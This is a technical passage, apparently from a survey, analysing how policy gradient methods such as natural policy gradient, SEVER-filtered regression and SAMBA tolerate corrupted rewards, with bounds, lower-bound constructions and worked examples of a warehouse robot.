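The proof treats learning as a repeated game against changing costs. Agarwal and colleagues credit this approach to Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), who proved guarantees for decision problems that change over time. Their algorithm includes softmax NPG as a special case. Suppose true costs and readings lie between 0 and 1, and let L̃ₜ be the long-run cost under the readings at update t. The NPG update makes each action's new probability proportional to πₜ(a|s) · exp(−αQ̃ₜ(s,a)), where Q̃ₜ is the action's measured long-run cost and α sets the step size.

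Consider a single state first. Let Dₜ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy to the optimal one in that state,

Dₜ = Σₐ π*(a|s) log( π*(a|s) / πₜ(a|s) )

This is never negative, and it is at most log|A| if training begins with equal probabilities for all |A| actions. One update lowers it by at least

α Σₐ [πₜ(a|s) − π*(a|s)] Q̃ₜ(s,a) − α²/(8(1−γ)²)

The sum is the excess, which is how much more the current policy's choice of action costs than the optimal policy's on the current readings. A large excess therefore moves the policy towards π*. Since D cannot fall below zero, the total excess over T updates is at most log|A|/α + αT/(8(1−γ)²), whatever the order of the readings. With the best choice of α, the average excess per update is at most √(log|A|/(2T))/(1−γ).

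The performance difference lemma then combines the states. The measured gap L̃ₜ(πₜ) − L̃ₜ(π*) is the effective horizon times the average excess over the states that π* visits. False costs do not change where π* goes, so these weights are the same at every update and the bound on each state's average excess carries over to the whole. Passing from measured to true costs adds at most 2δ/(1−γ), which gives

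average gap ≤ 2δ/(1−γ) + √(log|A|/(2T)) / (1−γ)²

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 1. The second, the optimisation term, is 0.59 after 10,000 updates and 0.06 after a million. With fixed errors, it would be at most 0.02 after 10,000 updates, because each update would improve the same objective, as the proof of NPG's faster rate requires. An adversary who adapts the errors to the learner can weaken the guarantee on training time, but if the errors are uniformly bounded, the limit that remains after long training depends on their size and is the same as for fixed errors.

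The argument does not bound the last policy's gap, but the same bound applies if the learner keeps the policy whose long-run cost, measured when that policy was current, was lowest. That measurement is no higher than the average measurement, which exceeds the optimal policy's true cost by at most δ/(1−γ) plus the optimisation term. The kept policy's true cost exceeds its measured cost by at most another δ/(1−γ).

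The proof depends on small steps. For 10,000 updates in this example, the best α is about 0.0024, so no update changes the odds between two actions by more than about 2.4%. Policy iteration instead switches straight to whichever action looks best in each state. Ignoring constants, the classical bound that Agarwal and colleagues quote for it is the largest error in the values times 1/(1−γ)². Changing costs can put an error of δ/(1−γ) in the values, so the bound becomes δ/(1−γ)³. This is 50 in the example, where long-run costs cannot exceed 10, so the bound guarantees nothing about policy iteration there, though it doesn't prove that policy iteration does badly either.

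Changing errors can be safer than fixed ones. By the exploitation inequality of the previous section, the first term is really the average of Δₜ(π*) − Δₜ(πₜ), the summed errors along the optimal policy minus those along the current one. If each update brings fresh errors with mean zero, drawn independently of the current policy, this average tends to zero. The learner can exploit an error only if it lasts long enough or recurs in step with the policy. Suppose the robot's gauge reads the tight turn 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low, with equal probability. If the error is fixed for each robot at manufacture, half of the robots learn the tight turn and lose 3. If it is redrawn independently at every update, the readings of 1.1 and 0.3 average to the true 0.7, and with small steps every robot learns the wide turn.

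### Plateaus after a temporary fault

The regret argument does not apply to plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy. The gradient for each action shrinks with that action's probability, so it is close to zero at any nearly deterministic policy, good or bad. A temporary error in the rewards can therefore push the learner to a bad policy of this kind and leave it there.

Suppose the gauge reads too low until the robot turns tight 99.9% of the time, and then a technician repairs the gauge. With a step size of 0.1 and correct readings, NPG takes 23 updates to return to choosing each turn half the time, while plain softmax gradient ascent takes about 1,700. If the fault had lasted until the wide turn was a hundred times rarer, NPG would take 39 updates and plain ascent about 170,000.

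Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent with exact gradients eventually reaches the optimum if every state has some chance of being a starting state in training. Their proof gives no convergence rate, and they conjectured that the time could be exponential in quantities such as the number of states. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Li and co-authors that it can take exponential time. We can therefore infer little from a bound on the final gap about a run that stops long before convergence.

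### Values that the model cannot represent

The regret argument also relied on the table of states and actions, which let NPG use the exact measured Q-value of every pair. A learner with fewer parameters can only approximate these values.

For NPG with a linear fit to the Q-values, Agarwal and colleagues bound the expected gap of the best policy found. Leaving out the optimisation term, which again shrinks as 1/√T, the bound is

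√( 4|A|κ·ε_stat / (1−γ)³ ) + √( 4|A|·ε_bias ) / (1−γ)

The first quantity, ε_stat, is the extra squared error from fitting the wrong coefficients, and more clean data reduces it. The second, ε_bias, is the squared error that even the best coefficients leave on states the optimal policy visits, however much data the learner collects. The factor κ measures how well the training data cover the directions in feature space that matter to the optimal policy, so a poor starting distribution is a problem here, although it was not for exact NPG.

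Suppose the features can represent the true Q-values exactly, so that ε_bias is zero. Fitting to corrupted values adds a squared error of at most (δ/(1−γ))². Substituting this for ε_stat gives a gap of up to 2√(|A|κ) · δ/(1−γ)^2.5. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 890δ, or 45 times the tabular ceiling. The substitution is crude because it treats a systematic error as an arbitrary fitting error, and the true worst-case gap may be much smaller. Even so, the tabular ceiling does not automatically apply to a learner that generalises between states.

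For more general policies, Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg (2022), in *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings*, prove that NPG can bring its gap to the best policy in its class below any chosen tolerance plus a term proportional to √E/(1−γ). Here E is the largest mean squared error, over the policies in the class, in fitting a policy's advantages with its score vectors. This term is present even with perfect rewards. They bound the gap for the plain policy gradient only under a strong additional assumption.

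### Wrong weights and wrong costs

Practical policy gradients are biased even when every cost is correct. The policy gradient formula weights the state at step t by γᵗ, so later states count less, but popular implementations such as PPO usually collect states in a buffer and sample them uniformly, without that factor. Wang, He and Duan (2025) examine the effect of this mismatch in *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch*.

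For tabular policies, using the wrong state weights in the gradient does not change the optimum. A version of gradient domination has been proved for this biased gradient, and softmax ascent along it still converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided that runs can start in every non-terminal state. The softmax slope is d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a). A wrong but positive weight d(s) makes learning in a state faster or slower, but the sign of the advantage A(s,a) still decides which actions become more likely. A cost error enters through A(s,a) and can reverse that sign, as it did for the tight turn. The convergence result for wrong state weights is therefore no evidence that tabular policy gradients still reach an optimal policy when the costs are wrong.

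Wang, He and Duan ran both versions on a small car-rental problem and a 4 × 4 grid, and both reached the same optimum at different speeds. The biased version was faster on the grid with a single-parameter policy. They also cite earlier work in which omitting the discount led to arbitrarily poor policies in some settings. That can happen when states share parameters, because an update may then help one state and harm another, and the weights on the states determine which effect counts more.

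For general policies, their guarantee concerns only the size of the gradient. The average squared gradient falls as training continues, but not below a floor set by the bias. Uniformly corrupted costs lead to a floor of the same kind. With exact gradients of the corrupted costs and a sufficiently small step size η,

average ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2[L(π₀) − L(π*)]/(ηT) + G²δ²/(1−γ)³

This also holds when the errors change, since each update needs only a bound on the current gradient error. Most guarantees for neural policies are of this type, but even these need assumptions. For example, Yuan and colleagues caution that multi-layer networks may violate their smoothness condition unless the parameters are restricted.

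Without gradient domination, a small gradient implies a small gap only under some other assumption. Yuan and colleagues, for example, assume that every direction in parameter space changes the policy's behaviour appreciably. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of the score vector with itself, must have no eigenvalue below some positive number m. The gap is then at most (G/m)‖∇L‖ plus a term for advantages that the policy class cannot fit. At the corruption floor, the first term becomes G²δ/(m(1−γ)^1.5).

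In a large model, m has to be very small. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix sum to at most G², so with n parameters the smallest is at most G²/n, and the bound on the gap is at least nδ/(1−γ)^1.5. For a network with only 1,000 parameters, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this is about 32, more than three times the whole range of long-run costs. The bound then rules out nothing, so we can't use it to tell whether small errors barely affect a network or make it fail completely.

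## Gradient methods when some episodes are corrupted

The uniform bound does not cover a sensor that is right in 99 runs out of 100 and wildly wrong in the other. The corrupted-fraction model of Zhang and colleagues covers this case with an adversary that may alter the rewards and next states in a share ε of the training episodes. Most earlier work on adversarial rewards assumed that the adversary chose the false rewards before an episode began, so a learner could protect itself by choosing actions at random. In this model, the adversary responds to each action as it happens, so choosing actions at random no longer protects the learner.

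### A loss that no learner can rule out

For any learning algorithm, Zhang and colleagues construct a decision problem in which the algorithm has at least a one-in-four chance of ending with a gap of ε/(2(1−γ)). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.05. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 10, so the unavoidable gap is 0.5% of the maximum.

The problem has three states. In the first, the learner chooses action A or B and then moves to a good state, where the reward is 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, where it is 0. Action B reaches the good state with probability 1/2. Action A reaches it with probability (1−ε)/2 in one version of the problem and (1+ε)/2 in the other, so B is better in the first version and A in the second. In both versions, choosing the worse action lowers the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2.

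With ε = 0.01, A succeeds 49.5% of the time in the first version. The adversary turns enough of A's failures into successes to raise the rate to 50.5%, as in the second version. This requires altering about 1% of the episodes in which the learner chooses A, and the adversary stays within the allowance with probability at least 1/2. The data then look the same in both versions, so the learner can only guess, and in at least one version it guesses wrong half of the time.

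In this proof the adversary falsifies next states. If an episode has only one step, he can achieve the same effect by falsifying rewards, making a lever that gives a reward of 1 in 49.5% of pulls appear to give it in 50.5%. In longer episodes, falsifying only the rewards would be less effective here, because the learner would still see which state it had reached and could learn that state's reward from uncorrupted episodes.

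### Why natural policy gradient keeps some accuracy

If the false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary NPG reaches a gap of order √ε. It needs no filter, and its settings don't depend on ε. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that every policy's Q-values are an exact linear function of the features φ(s,a), with a coefficient vector whose norm is at most some W. The tabular case satisfies this, with one feature per state-action pair.

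The second is an exploratory reset distribution ν, from which the learner draws a state and an action to start each run. It must cover the states that the optimal policy visits, as measured by the factor κ from the previous section. In a table, κ is the largest value of

(d^π*(s)/|A|) / ν(s,a)

over all pairs, where d^π* is the optimal policy's visitation distribution. If ν follows the optimal policy's states and picks actions uniformly, κ is 1. If ν starts ten times too rarely in some state that matters, κ is 10.

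Each run produces one data point for the regression. The learner starts from ν, follows its policy, stops with probability 1−γ at each step, and records the state and action where it stopped. It then continues, again stopping with probability 1−γ at each step, and adds up the rewards. The sum needs no discounting because the run continues for t further steps with probability γᵗ, so the average sum is exactly the Q-value. With γ = 0.9, this second part lasts ten steps on average. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, a corrupted sum can differ from the true one by at most the number of steps in this part.

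Suppose every episode lasts ten steps and an adversary corrupts 1% of the episodes. If the adversary spreads the false reward totals evenly over all state-action pairs, each estimate shifts by up to 0.1, and the mean squared error is up to 0.01. If the adversary puts them all on pairs that make up only 1% of the data, the estimates for those pairs shift by up to 10, and the mean squared error is up to 0.01 × 10² = 1. Because concentrating the attack makes the error a hundred times larger, the worst-case mean squared error grows like ε, the fraction of corrupted episodes, and not like ε². Averaging over the clean data reduces the sampling noise but does not remove this error.

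This error is the ε_stat in the previous section's bound for NPG with a linear fit. The regret argument behind that bound averages the square root of each update's ε_stat, so an error of order ε becomes a gap of order √ε.

The adversary can also choose when to attack. If it corrupts 1% of the runs in every batch, the square root of the corrupted fraction averages 0.1 across batches, but if it corrupts every run in 1% of the batches and none in the rest, the average is only 0.01. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, spreading the corruption evenly is the worst case for this bound, so the guarantee holds for any timing.

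For a table, Zhang and colleagues obtain a gap of order

√( |A|κε / (1−γ)⁵ )

With γ = 0.9, four actions and κ = 1, this bound is about 632√ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.01 it is 63, which is useless because no gap can exceed 10. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)³/(|A|κ), which is 0.00025, or one corrupted episode in 4,000. With γ = 0.99, the threshold would be one in 4 million. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all those that training produced. Halving the optimisation error requires about 64 times as many episodes.

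For a table, most of this looseness comes from measuring errors by their squares. Suppose the adversary alters only rewards. Each false sum then changes the total for one pair by at most H, the length of a run, so the average absolute error over the data is at most εH, however he distributes the false sums. A run stops at its starting pair with probability 1−γ, so each pair's share of the data is at least (1−γ)d^π*(s)/(|A|κ). Summed over actions and weighted by the optimal policy's states, the absolute error is therefore at most |A|κεH/(1−γ). The effective horizon multiplies this once more, and with H close to 1/(1−γ) the gap is at most about

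|A|κε / (1−γ)³

plus terms that vanish with more data and more updates. In the same example this is 4,000ε. At ε = 0.00025 it allows a gap of 1, where the square-root bound allows 10. It is still 800 times the lower bound of 5ε, but both are now proportional to ε.

This shortcut fails when situations share features, because a false sum in one situation can then shift the estimates in others. Suppose a single feature is 0.1 in ordinary situations and 1 in rare ones that make up 1% of the data, and the true Q-value is ten times the feature, so 1 in ordinary situations and 10 in rare ones. If the adversary makes every rare run return 0, least squares cuts the fitted coefficient from 10 to about 5, and the estimate for ordinary situations falls from 1 to 0.5. The same false reduction on the same number of ordinary runs would have lowered that estimate by only 0.05. More generally, if the adversary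 corrupts all the rare situations, they make up a share ε of the data, and their feature is 1/√ε times as large as the ordinary one, the estimate for ordinary situations shifts by about √ε/2 times the error in each false sum. An adversary can therefore actually cause the √ε error in the regression when features are shared.

### Unbounded rewards and the SEVER filter

All of this depended on a cap on the false returns. Without one, a single false return of a million in a batch of 10,000 shifts the average by 100, ten times the range of long-run rewards in the example. Clipping does not solve the problem here, because true rewards can also be of any size, provided each reward has a mean between 0 and 1 and a variance of at most σ².

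The Filtered Policy Gradient algorithm keeps the natural policy gradient (NPG) update but replaces least squares with SEVER, a robust method published by Diakonikolas and co-authors in 2019. SEVER fits the regression to all the data, then computes the gradient of each point's squared error, which measures how strongly and in which direction the point pulls on the fitted coefficients. It subtracts the average gradient from each one, finds the direction in which the centered gradients vary most, and scores each point by the square of its centered gradient's component in that direction. If the average score is below a threshold, SEVER accepts the fit. Otherwise it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, removes every point that scores above it, and fits again.

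Suppose we are estimating one Q-value. Honest returns average 7 with a standard deviation of 3, and 100 of the 10,000 returns are false and equal 1,007. The first fit gives 17. A typical honest return is 10 away from this estimate and scores about 109 (leaving out a common factor), while each false return is 990 away and scores 980,100. The random cut-off removes all the false returns and, on average, one honest one. The next fit gives 7, the average score falls to 9, and the filter stops.

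A careful adversary will use smaller false returns, which do less harm but are harder to detect. If the 100 false returns are each 37, they move the average only to 7.3 and roughly double the average score, from 9 to 18, which a threshold with some slack will allow. In general, if a share ε of the points can add no more than σ² to the variance, they can shift the average by at most σ√ε, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

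The guarantee is weaker with many features. SEVER limits the remaining slope of the true regression loss to order √ε. If the data hardly cover some direction in feature space, the loss is almost flat there, so the coefficients can have a large error even when the slope is small. The excess squared error can then be as large as the slope times the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, so it is of order √ε rather than ε. The regret argument takes another square root, which makes the final gap of order ε^(1/4).

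Zhang and colleagues had to rework the analysis of SEVER for this purpose. The original guarantee holds only with probability 9/10, but a learner that runs a regression at every update needs a bound on the average error. SEVER also fails when more than some constant share of a batch is corrupted. Because the adversary can corrupt only a fraction ε of episodes on average, this can happen in only a few batches, and the proof assumes the largest possible regression error for each of them.

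### Learning without exploratory starts

Many learners have to start every run from the same place and find the important states for themselves, unlike a robot whose designer can place it anywhere in a building. For such learners, Zhang and colleagues adapt Policy Cover-Policy Gradient, an algorithm that stores its past policies and starts new runs from the states and actions they reach. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward wherever the stored policies have rarely encountered similar features, which pushes the next policy into unfamiliar parts of the problem.

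Corruption distorts the Q-value regression, as before, and false visits also distort the record of what the learner has explored. Aiming for a smaller gap α requires more rounds of exploration, which increases the damage from corruption. The bound therefore contains one term that grows with α and another of order d²ε/α⁶, where d is the number of features. Setting α = ε^(1/7) balances the two terms in ε and gives a gap of order d²ε^(1/7) when false rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer must know ε to choose this setting.

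Halving the bound requires reducing the corrupted fraction by a factor of 4 for NPG with bounded rewards, 16 for the filtered version with unbounded rewards, and 128 for the version that explores. With ten features and γ = 0.9, the last bound falls below the full range of 10 only when ε is under one in 10 million, even if we drop every factor except d² and ε^(1/7). Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can explore on its own without this dependence on the number of features.

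### How much of the distance later work has closed

They also left open the best possible rate, since their lower bound is of order ε and their upper bound for unbounded rewards is of order ε^(1/4). The closest later result is for Q-learning. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, prove upper and lower bounds of order √ε on the error in estimating the optimal Q-values. Their algorithm replaces the plain average of the rewards for each state-action pair with a trimmed mean. It uses half of the rewards to set limits, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall within those limits. It also discards any estimate too large to be plausible.

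The lower bound comes from rewards that are naturally erratic. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.1 and its variance is about 1. An adversary who can falsify 1% of readings can make a lever that always gives 0 look exactly like this one. No filter can distinguish the two, because the large rewards are genuine in one case. In general, a reward of 1/√ε with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, has mean √ε and variance near 1.

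The same example also limits what a policy can achieve. If we add a second lever that always pays 0.05, the first lever is better by 0.05 when the large payments are genuine and worse by 0.05 when the adversary forged them. A learner that cannot tell which is true must lose at least 0.025 per pull in one of the two cases. This is five times the older lower bound of ε/2, and at ε = 0.0001 the same construction gives a loss fifty times that bound. So under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, the best rate for unbounded rewards lies between √ε and ε^(1/4).

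Maity and Mitra show that if each state-action pair always gives the same true reward, the median of the pair's readings recovers that reward exactly in the long run for any ε below 1/2, however large the false readings are. In their setting, a coin toss that doesn't depend on the learner's action decides which readings the adversary may falsify, so uncorrupted readings form a majority for every pair. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues is stronger because it can target a rare action. If that action makes up less than 2ε of the data, the adversary can falsify more than half of the action's readings and so set their median to any value.

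Their upper bound also contains a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the share of steps on which the learner visits the rarest state-action pair. With 400 pairs visited equally often, this factor is 400. The lower bound has no such factor, because they prove it for a learner that observes every pair at every step. The two bounds therefore depend on ε, the horizon and the noise in the same way, but they leave the effect of rare visits unsettled.

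*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies several learners trained on recorded preferences, and its bound on the gap also includes a term proportional to √ε.

### When the total corruption has a limit

A fixed budget C does less harm to NPG, too, as training goes on. If the adversary can corrupt only 100 episodes, the corrupted fraction ε is 0.0001 after a million episodes and 0.000001 after 100 million. Over the same span, the tabular NPG bound in the running example falls from 6.3 to 0.63, and the tighter bound for false rewards falls from 0.4 to 0.004.

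Algorithms for this setting are designed to keep regret low without knowing C. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, by Lykouris and co-authors, allows both false rewards and false next states. Zhang and colleagues give the regret of the Lykouris approach over T episodes as about C√T for tabular problems and C²√T for linear ones. Over a million episodes, the first bound guarantees nothing once 1,000 episodes are corrupted, and the second guarantees nothing after only 32. Ignoring other factors, the later tabular bound of Wei and colleagues still limits the average loss to about 0.002 per episode when 1,000 of the million episodes are corrupted.

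Neither result is about a gradient method. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, provide one for the bandit, a problem with a single state and K actions, or arms. The adversary sees the learner's current probabilities, but not its next choice, and changes the arms' expected rewards. Each round uses up as much of his budget as the largest change to any arm. The learner uses SAMBA, a policy-gradient algorithm that Walton and Denisov designed for uncorrupted bandits. Its regret over T rounds is

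O( K log T / Δ ) + O( C / Δ )

where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the second best. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the cost of corruption.

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA's bound asymptotically optimal, which is true if Δ, the gap between the two best arms, is a constant. The bound's corruption term is C/Δ, while the known lower bound has C, so the two terms differ by a factor of 100 when Δ = 0.01. Earlier efficient algorithms have a corruption term of C but a learning term of K log²T/Δ. Ignoring constants, with nine arms, Δ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, SAMBA's bound is smaller than theirs only for C below about 1,200.

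The guarantee also holds only if the step size is below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's expected reward. If the two best arms have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 0.125, and if they have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 0.011. A designer who does not know how close these rewards are cannot be sure the step size is small enough.

### Recovery after a burst

Suppose the warehouse robot treats each turn as a separate episode, so γ plays no part, and makes 100 turns per update. It starts with even odds of turning wide or tight and uses the NPG update with a step size of 0.1. During the first 100 updates, an attacker sets the recorded cost of every wide turn to 1 and of every tight turn to 0. Each update divides the odds of a wide turn by e^0.1, so after those 100 updates the robot turns wide about once in 22,000 turns.

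If the learner then had the true costs of both turns, 0.4 and 0.7, it would need 333 updates to return to even odds. But it can measure the cost of a wide turn only by making one. If it keeps its last estimate for any turn missing from a batch, the wide turn's estimate stays at 1 while the tight turn's is now correctly 0.7, so wide turns keep getting rarer. The expected number of wide turns in all remaining training, however long, is about 0.15. The robot therefore has roughly an 86% chance of never turning wide again, although every reading after the burst is correct.

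A little forced exploration prevents this. If the robot decides one turn in a hundred by tossing a coin, it makes a wide turn within a few updates, the estimate returns to 0.4, and recovery takes a little over 333 updates. The reset distribution of Zhang and colleagues also keeps every important action in the data, even when the policy has almost stopped choosing it. This is why their bound is no worse for a burst of false episodes than for the same number spread over training.

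With readings between 0 and 1, plain softmax gradient ascent is harder to push into this corner, because its shrinking gradient slows the false push too. But one reading outside that range can be enough. If the policy starts at even odds and the step size is 0.1, a single tight turn with a measured cost of −100 adds 5 to the tight turn's parameter and subtracts 5 from the wide turn's, and the chance of a wide turn again drops to about one in 22,000. Even with exact, correct gradients from then on, plain ascent needs about 370,000 updates to return to even odds.

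SAMBA's update avoids such long recoveries. Its leader is the arm with the highest probability. When another arm returns a reward R, that arm's probability p grows by αpR, where α is the step size. When the leader returns R, the probability p of each other arm falls by αp²R divided by the leader's probability. The leader then gets the remaining probability.

Suppose the attack has made the best arm less probable than another arm. Liu and colleagues track 1/p, where p is the best arm's probability. Each reward from the most probable arm raises 1/p by roughly a constant. When rewards are correct, 1/p falls on average by at least a fixed amount per round, however small p has become. So p shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the attack, whereas under the NPG update it shrinks exponentially.

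Suppose two arms pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.3, and the step size is 0.1. During a burst of 10,000 corrupted rounds, the better arm always pays 0 and the worse arm always pays 1. If p is the probability of choosing the better arm, the burst raises 1/p by about 0.1 per round, to 1,000. Afterwards 1/p falls by about 0.025 per round on average, so the better arm needs roughly 41,000 rounds to become the more likely choice again. The recovery time is long, but it is proportional to the length of the burst.

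If the best arm is still in the lead, undoing a corruption of size c in one round takes on average at most 4c/Δ rounds. With Δ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, that is at most 20 rounds. The corrupted update toward a worse arm and the later correction both contain the factor p², so the recovery time does not depend on how rarely the policy chose that arm.

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations of 100,000 rounds. In one set, the adversary spent a budget of 3,000 in consecutive rounds, starting a quarter of the way through. With ten arms, SAMBA's average regret was 1,055, compared with 3,323 for the best of the four other algorithms. With 30 arms, the figures were 3,534 and 10,189. SAMBA's lead shrank as the budget grew, which is consistent with a bound whose corruption term eventually dominates. The comparison did not include an ordinary softmax policy gradient.

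The way they count the budget also favours the learner. A change to an arm's expected reward counts against the adversary's budget even in rounds when the learner does not choose that arm. If the learner tries a good arm once in a hundred rounds, the adversary has to use budget in all hundred to keep it looking bad. An adversary who could see each choice first, and whose budget counted only changes to the rewards the learner observed, would need about a hundredth as much.

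## How smoothing and regularisation limit the exploitation of errors

The upper bounds so far apply to learners that can fully optimise the observed rewards. Most practical learners act partly at random, average over neighbouring policies, or are penalised for moving away from a policy that already works. Each of these constraints can keep a learner from fully exploiting an error, but each also reduces performance when the observed rewards are correct.

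### Random actions

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose any width for its turn, and treat each turn as a one-step episode. A standard policy for continuous actions draws the width a from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts m. The score is then (a − m)/σ², so the slope of the expected measured cost is

E[ (a − m) · c̃(a) ] / σ²

If no reading is off by more than δ, the slope is off by at most δ·E|a − m|/σ². A normal variable lies on average about 0.8σ from its mean, so the slope error is at most 0.8δ/σ, however sharply the reading errors vary between actions. The same bound holds for actions with several dimensions if each dimension has spread σ. Without random actions there is no such limit, because a tiny error that changes sharply between neighbouring actions can have a slope of any size.

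Halving the spread σ doubles the bound on the slope error. Let a now be the distance from the best width, let the true cost be a²/2 plus a constant, and let δ be 0.05. With σ = 0.2, the slope is off by at most 0.2, so the mean m settles within 0.2 of the best width. This raises the true cost by at most 0.2²/2 = 0.02. With σ = 0.02, the slope can be off by 2. Suppose the cost readings are 0.05 too low for every a above 1.9 and 0.05 too high below it. A learner that starts at a = 3 and takes small steps towards zero stops at about 1.9, because the measured cost falsely rises by 0.1 there. Its true cost is then about 1.8 above the minimum.

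That loss is 36δ, far above the 2δ ceiling for one-step problems, because the learner never reaches the lowest measured cost, which is still at the best width. A normal distribution with a small spread has to move through the false rise in measured cost to get there, whereas a table with one parameter per action can shift probability directly to actions beyond it.

Random actions add an average loss of σ²/2 per turn, even with perfect readings. Adding the loss from the misplaced mean gives a total of at most σ²/2 + 0.32δ²/σ², which is smallest at σ² = 0.8δ. For δ = 0.05, the best spread is σ = 0.2 and the total loss is at most 0.04. Removing the noise after training leaves only the loss from the misplaced mean, but many implementations train σ along with m. In this example, a smaller spread always lowers the true loss for a given m, so training gradually removes the protection.

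### Averaging over parameters

A learner can add noise to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. It perturbs the parameters, runs the resulting policy, and estimates the slope from how the total cost varies with the perturbation. Let F(θ) be the true long-run cost of a policy with d parameters θ, and suppose the measured cost F̃(θ) is never off by more than ν. Under the uniform bound, ν is δ/(1−γ). *Structured Policy Iteration for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) gives the gradient of the measured cost averaged over a ball of radius h. In the present notation it is

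(d/h) · E[ F̃(θ + hu) · u ]

where u is a random direction of length 1.

The error in this gradient has a component along some fixed direction, and only the part of u along that direction matters. The squared components of u add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the average absolute value of a component is at most 1/√d. The corruption therefore changes the gradient by at most (d/h)·ν/√d = √d·ν/h. Averaging also introduces a bias of its own. If the true gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, its average over the ball differs from its value at the centre by at most βh. The total error is at most

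√d·ν/h + βh

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at h = √(√d·ν/β), where it is 2√(β√d·ν). With d = 100, β = 1 and ν = 0.001, the best radius is 0.1 and the gradient error is at most 0.2. With a million parameters and the same β and ν, the best radius rises to 1 and the error bound to 2.

How much averaging helps depends on the shape of the error. Suppose the measured cost has a false dip, 0.001 deep, inside a ball of radius 0.05 around some bad parameters. In 100 dimensions, this ball has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰) of the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, so averaging the cost over the larger ball almost entirely removes the dip.

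Smoothing does not remove an error that changes linearly over a wide range of parameter values, because averaging a straight line leaves its slope unchanged. The robot's gauge produces an error of this kind. Let the policy's parameter p be the probability of a tight turn. The true long-run cost is 4 + 3p, but the gauge's readings give 4 − p. Averaging over nearby values of p leaves the measured slope at −1, for any radius that keeps those values between 0 and 1, so the robot still learns the tight turn.

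Suppose gradient domination holds in a common form, where the gap is at most ‖∇F‖²/(2μ) for some positive μ. The gradient error then limits the gap to 2(β/μ)√d·ν for a learner that stops where the averaged, measured gradient is zero. In the example with β = μ = 1, this bound is 0.02, or 20 times ν. A learner that could find the lowest measured cost among all parameters would have a gap of at most 2ν.

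### How much error a local search can tolerate

Without gradient domination, false local minima can trap the learner. In *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018) ask how large ν can be before a learner that sees only measured values can no longer escape them. Their target is a point where the true gradient has length at most x and the true function does not curve strongly downward in any direction (no curvature below −√(ρx), where ρ limits how fast the curvature changes). Such a point need not be a global optimum.

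Their algorithm follows the gradient of the measured function averaged over Gaussian perturbations, plus a little noise to push it off saddle points. It reaches the target in a polynomial number of evaluations if ν is at most about √(x³/ρ)/d. With ρ = 1, d = 100 and ν = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the smallest x this allows is about 0.22. The best earlier result they cite had d⁸ in the denominator instead of d.

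The factor of d comes from the curvature. Jin and colleagues use perturbations with a standard deviation of √(x/(ρd)) in each coordinate. Corruption changes the averaged gradient by about ν divided by this standard deviation, and the averaged curvature by about ν divided by its square. Keeping the gradient accurate only requires ν below about √(x³/ρ)/√d. Ruling out saddle points also requires accurate curvature, which lowers the limit on ν by another factor of √d.

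They also prove an almost matching lower bound. If the errors are larger by only logarithmic factors, there are functions on which every algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations fails with high probability. A random step of length h moves only about h/√d along any given direction, so in high dimensions a small error can hide a true slope along a single direction. An algorithm with unlimited evaluations could search a grid and tolerate ν up to about √(x³/ρ) in any dimension. In the example, it would reach x = 0.01 instead of 0.22. The measured values therefore contain enough information to find the better answer, but in the worst case no feasible search can find it.

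### Smoothed search in linear-quadratic control

Gradient domination does hold for the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the policy is a matrix K that turns the state into an action. *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019) extends a convergence proof by Fazel and co-authors to systems whose dynamics vary randomly. The cost is not convex in K, and it is infinite if K fails to stabilise the system, yet policy gradients reach the global optimum if the initial K is stabilising. *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2021) proves a similar result for control over a fixed number of steps. Both papers claim robustness to errors in the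 model of the dynamics, but not to false costs.

*Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization* (2018) analyses smoothed search in this problem, using a radius of order √x to reach a final gap of x. The search needs about 1/x² evaluations if it runs each perturbed policy alone, and about 1/x if it can compare two perturbed policies from the same random start. Its guarantee assumes that the costs are correct on average. If they are false, a radius of √x makes the corruption term √d·ν/√x. Under gradient domination, a gap of x corresponds to a gradient of order √x, so the search can guarantee that gap only if ν is below about x/√d. For d = 100 parameters and a gap of 0.01, ν must be below about 0.001.

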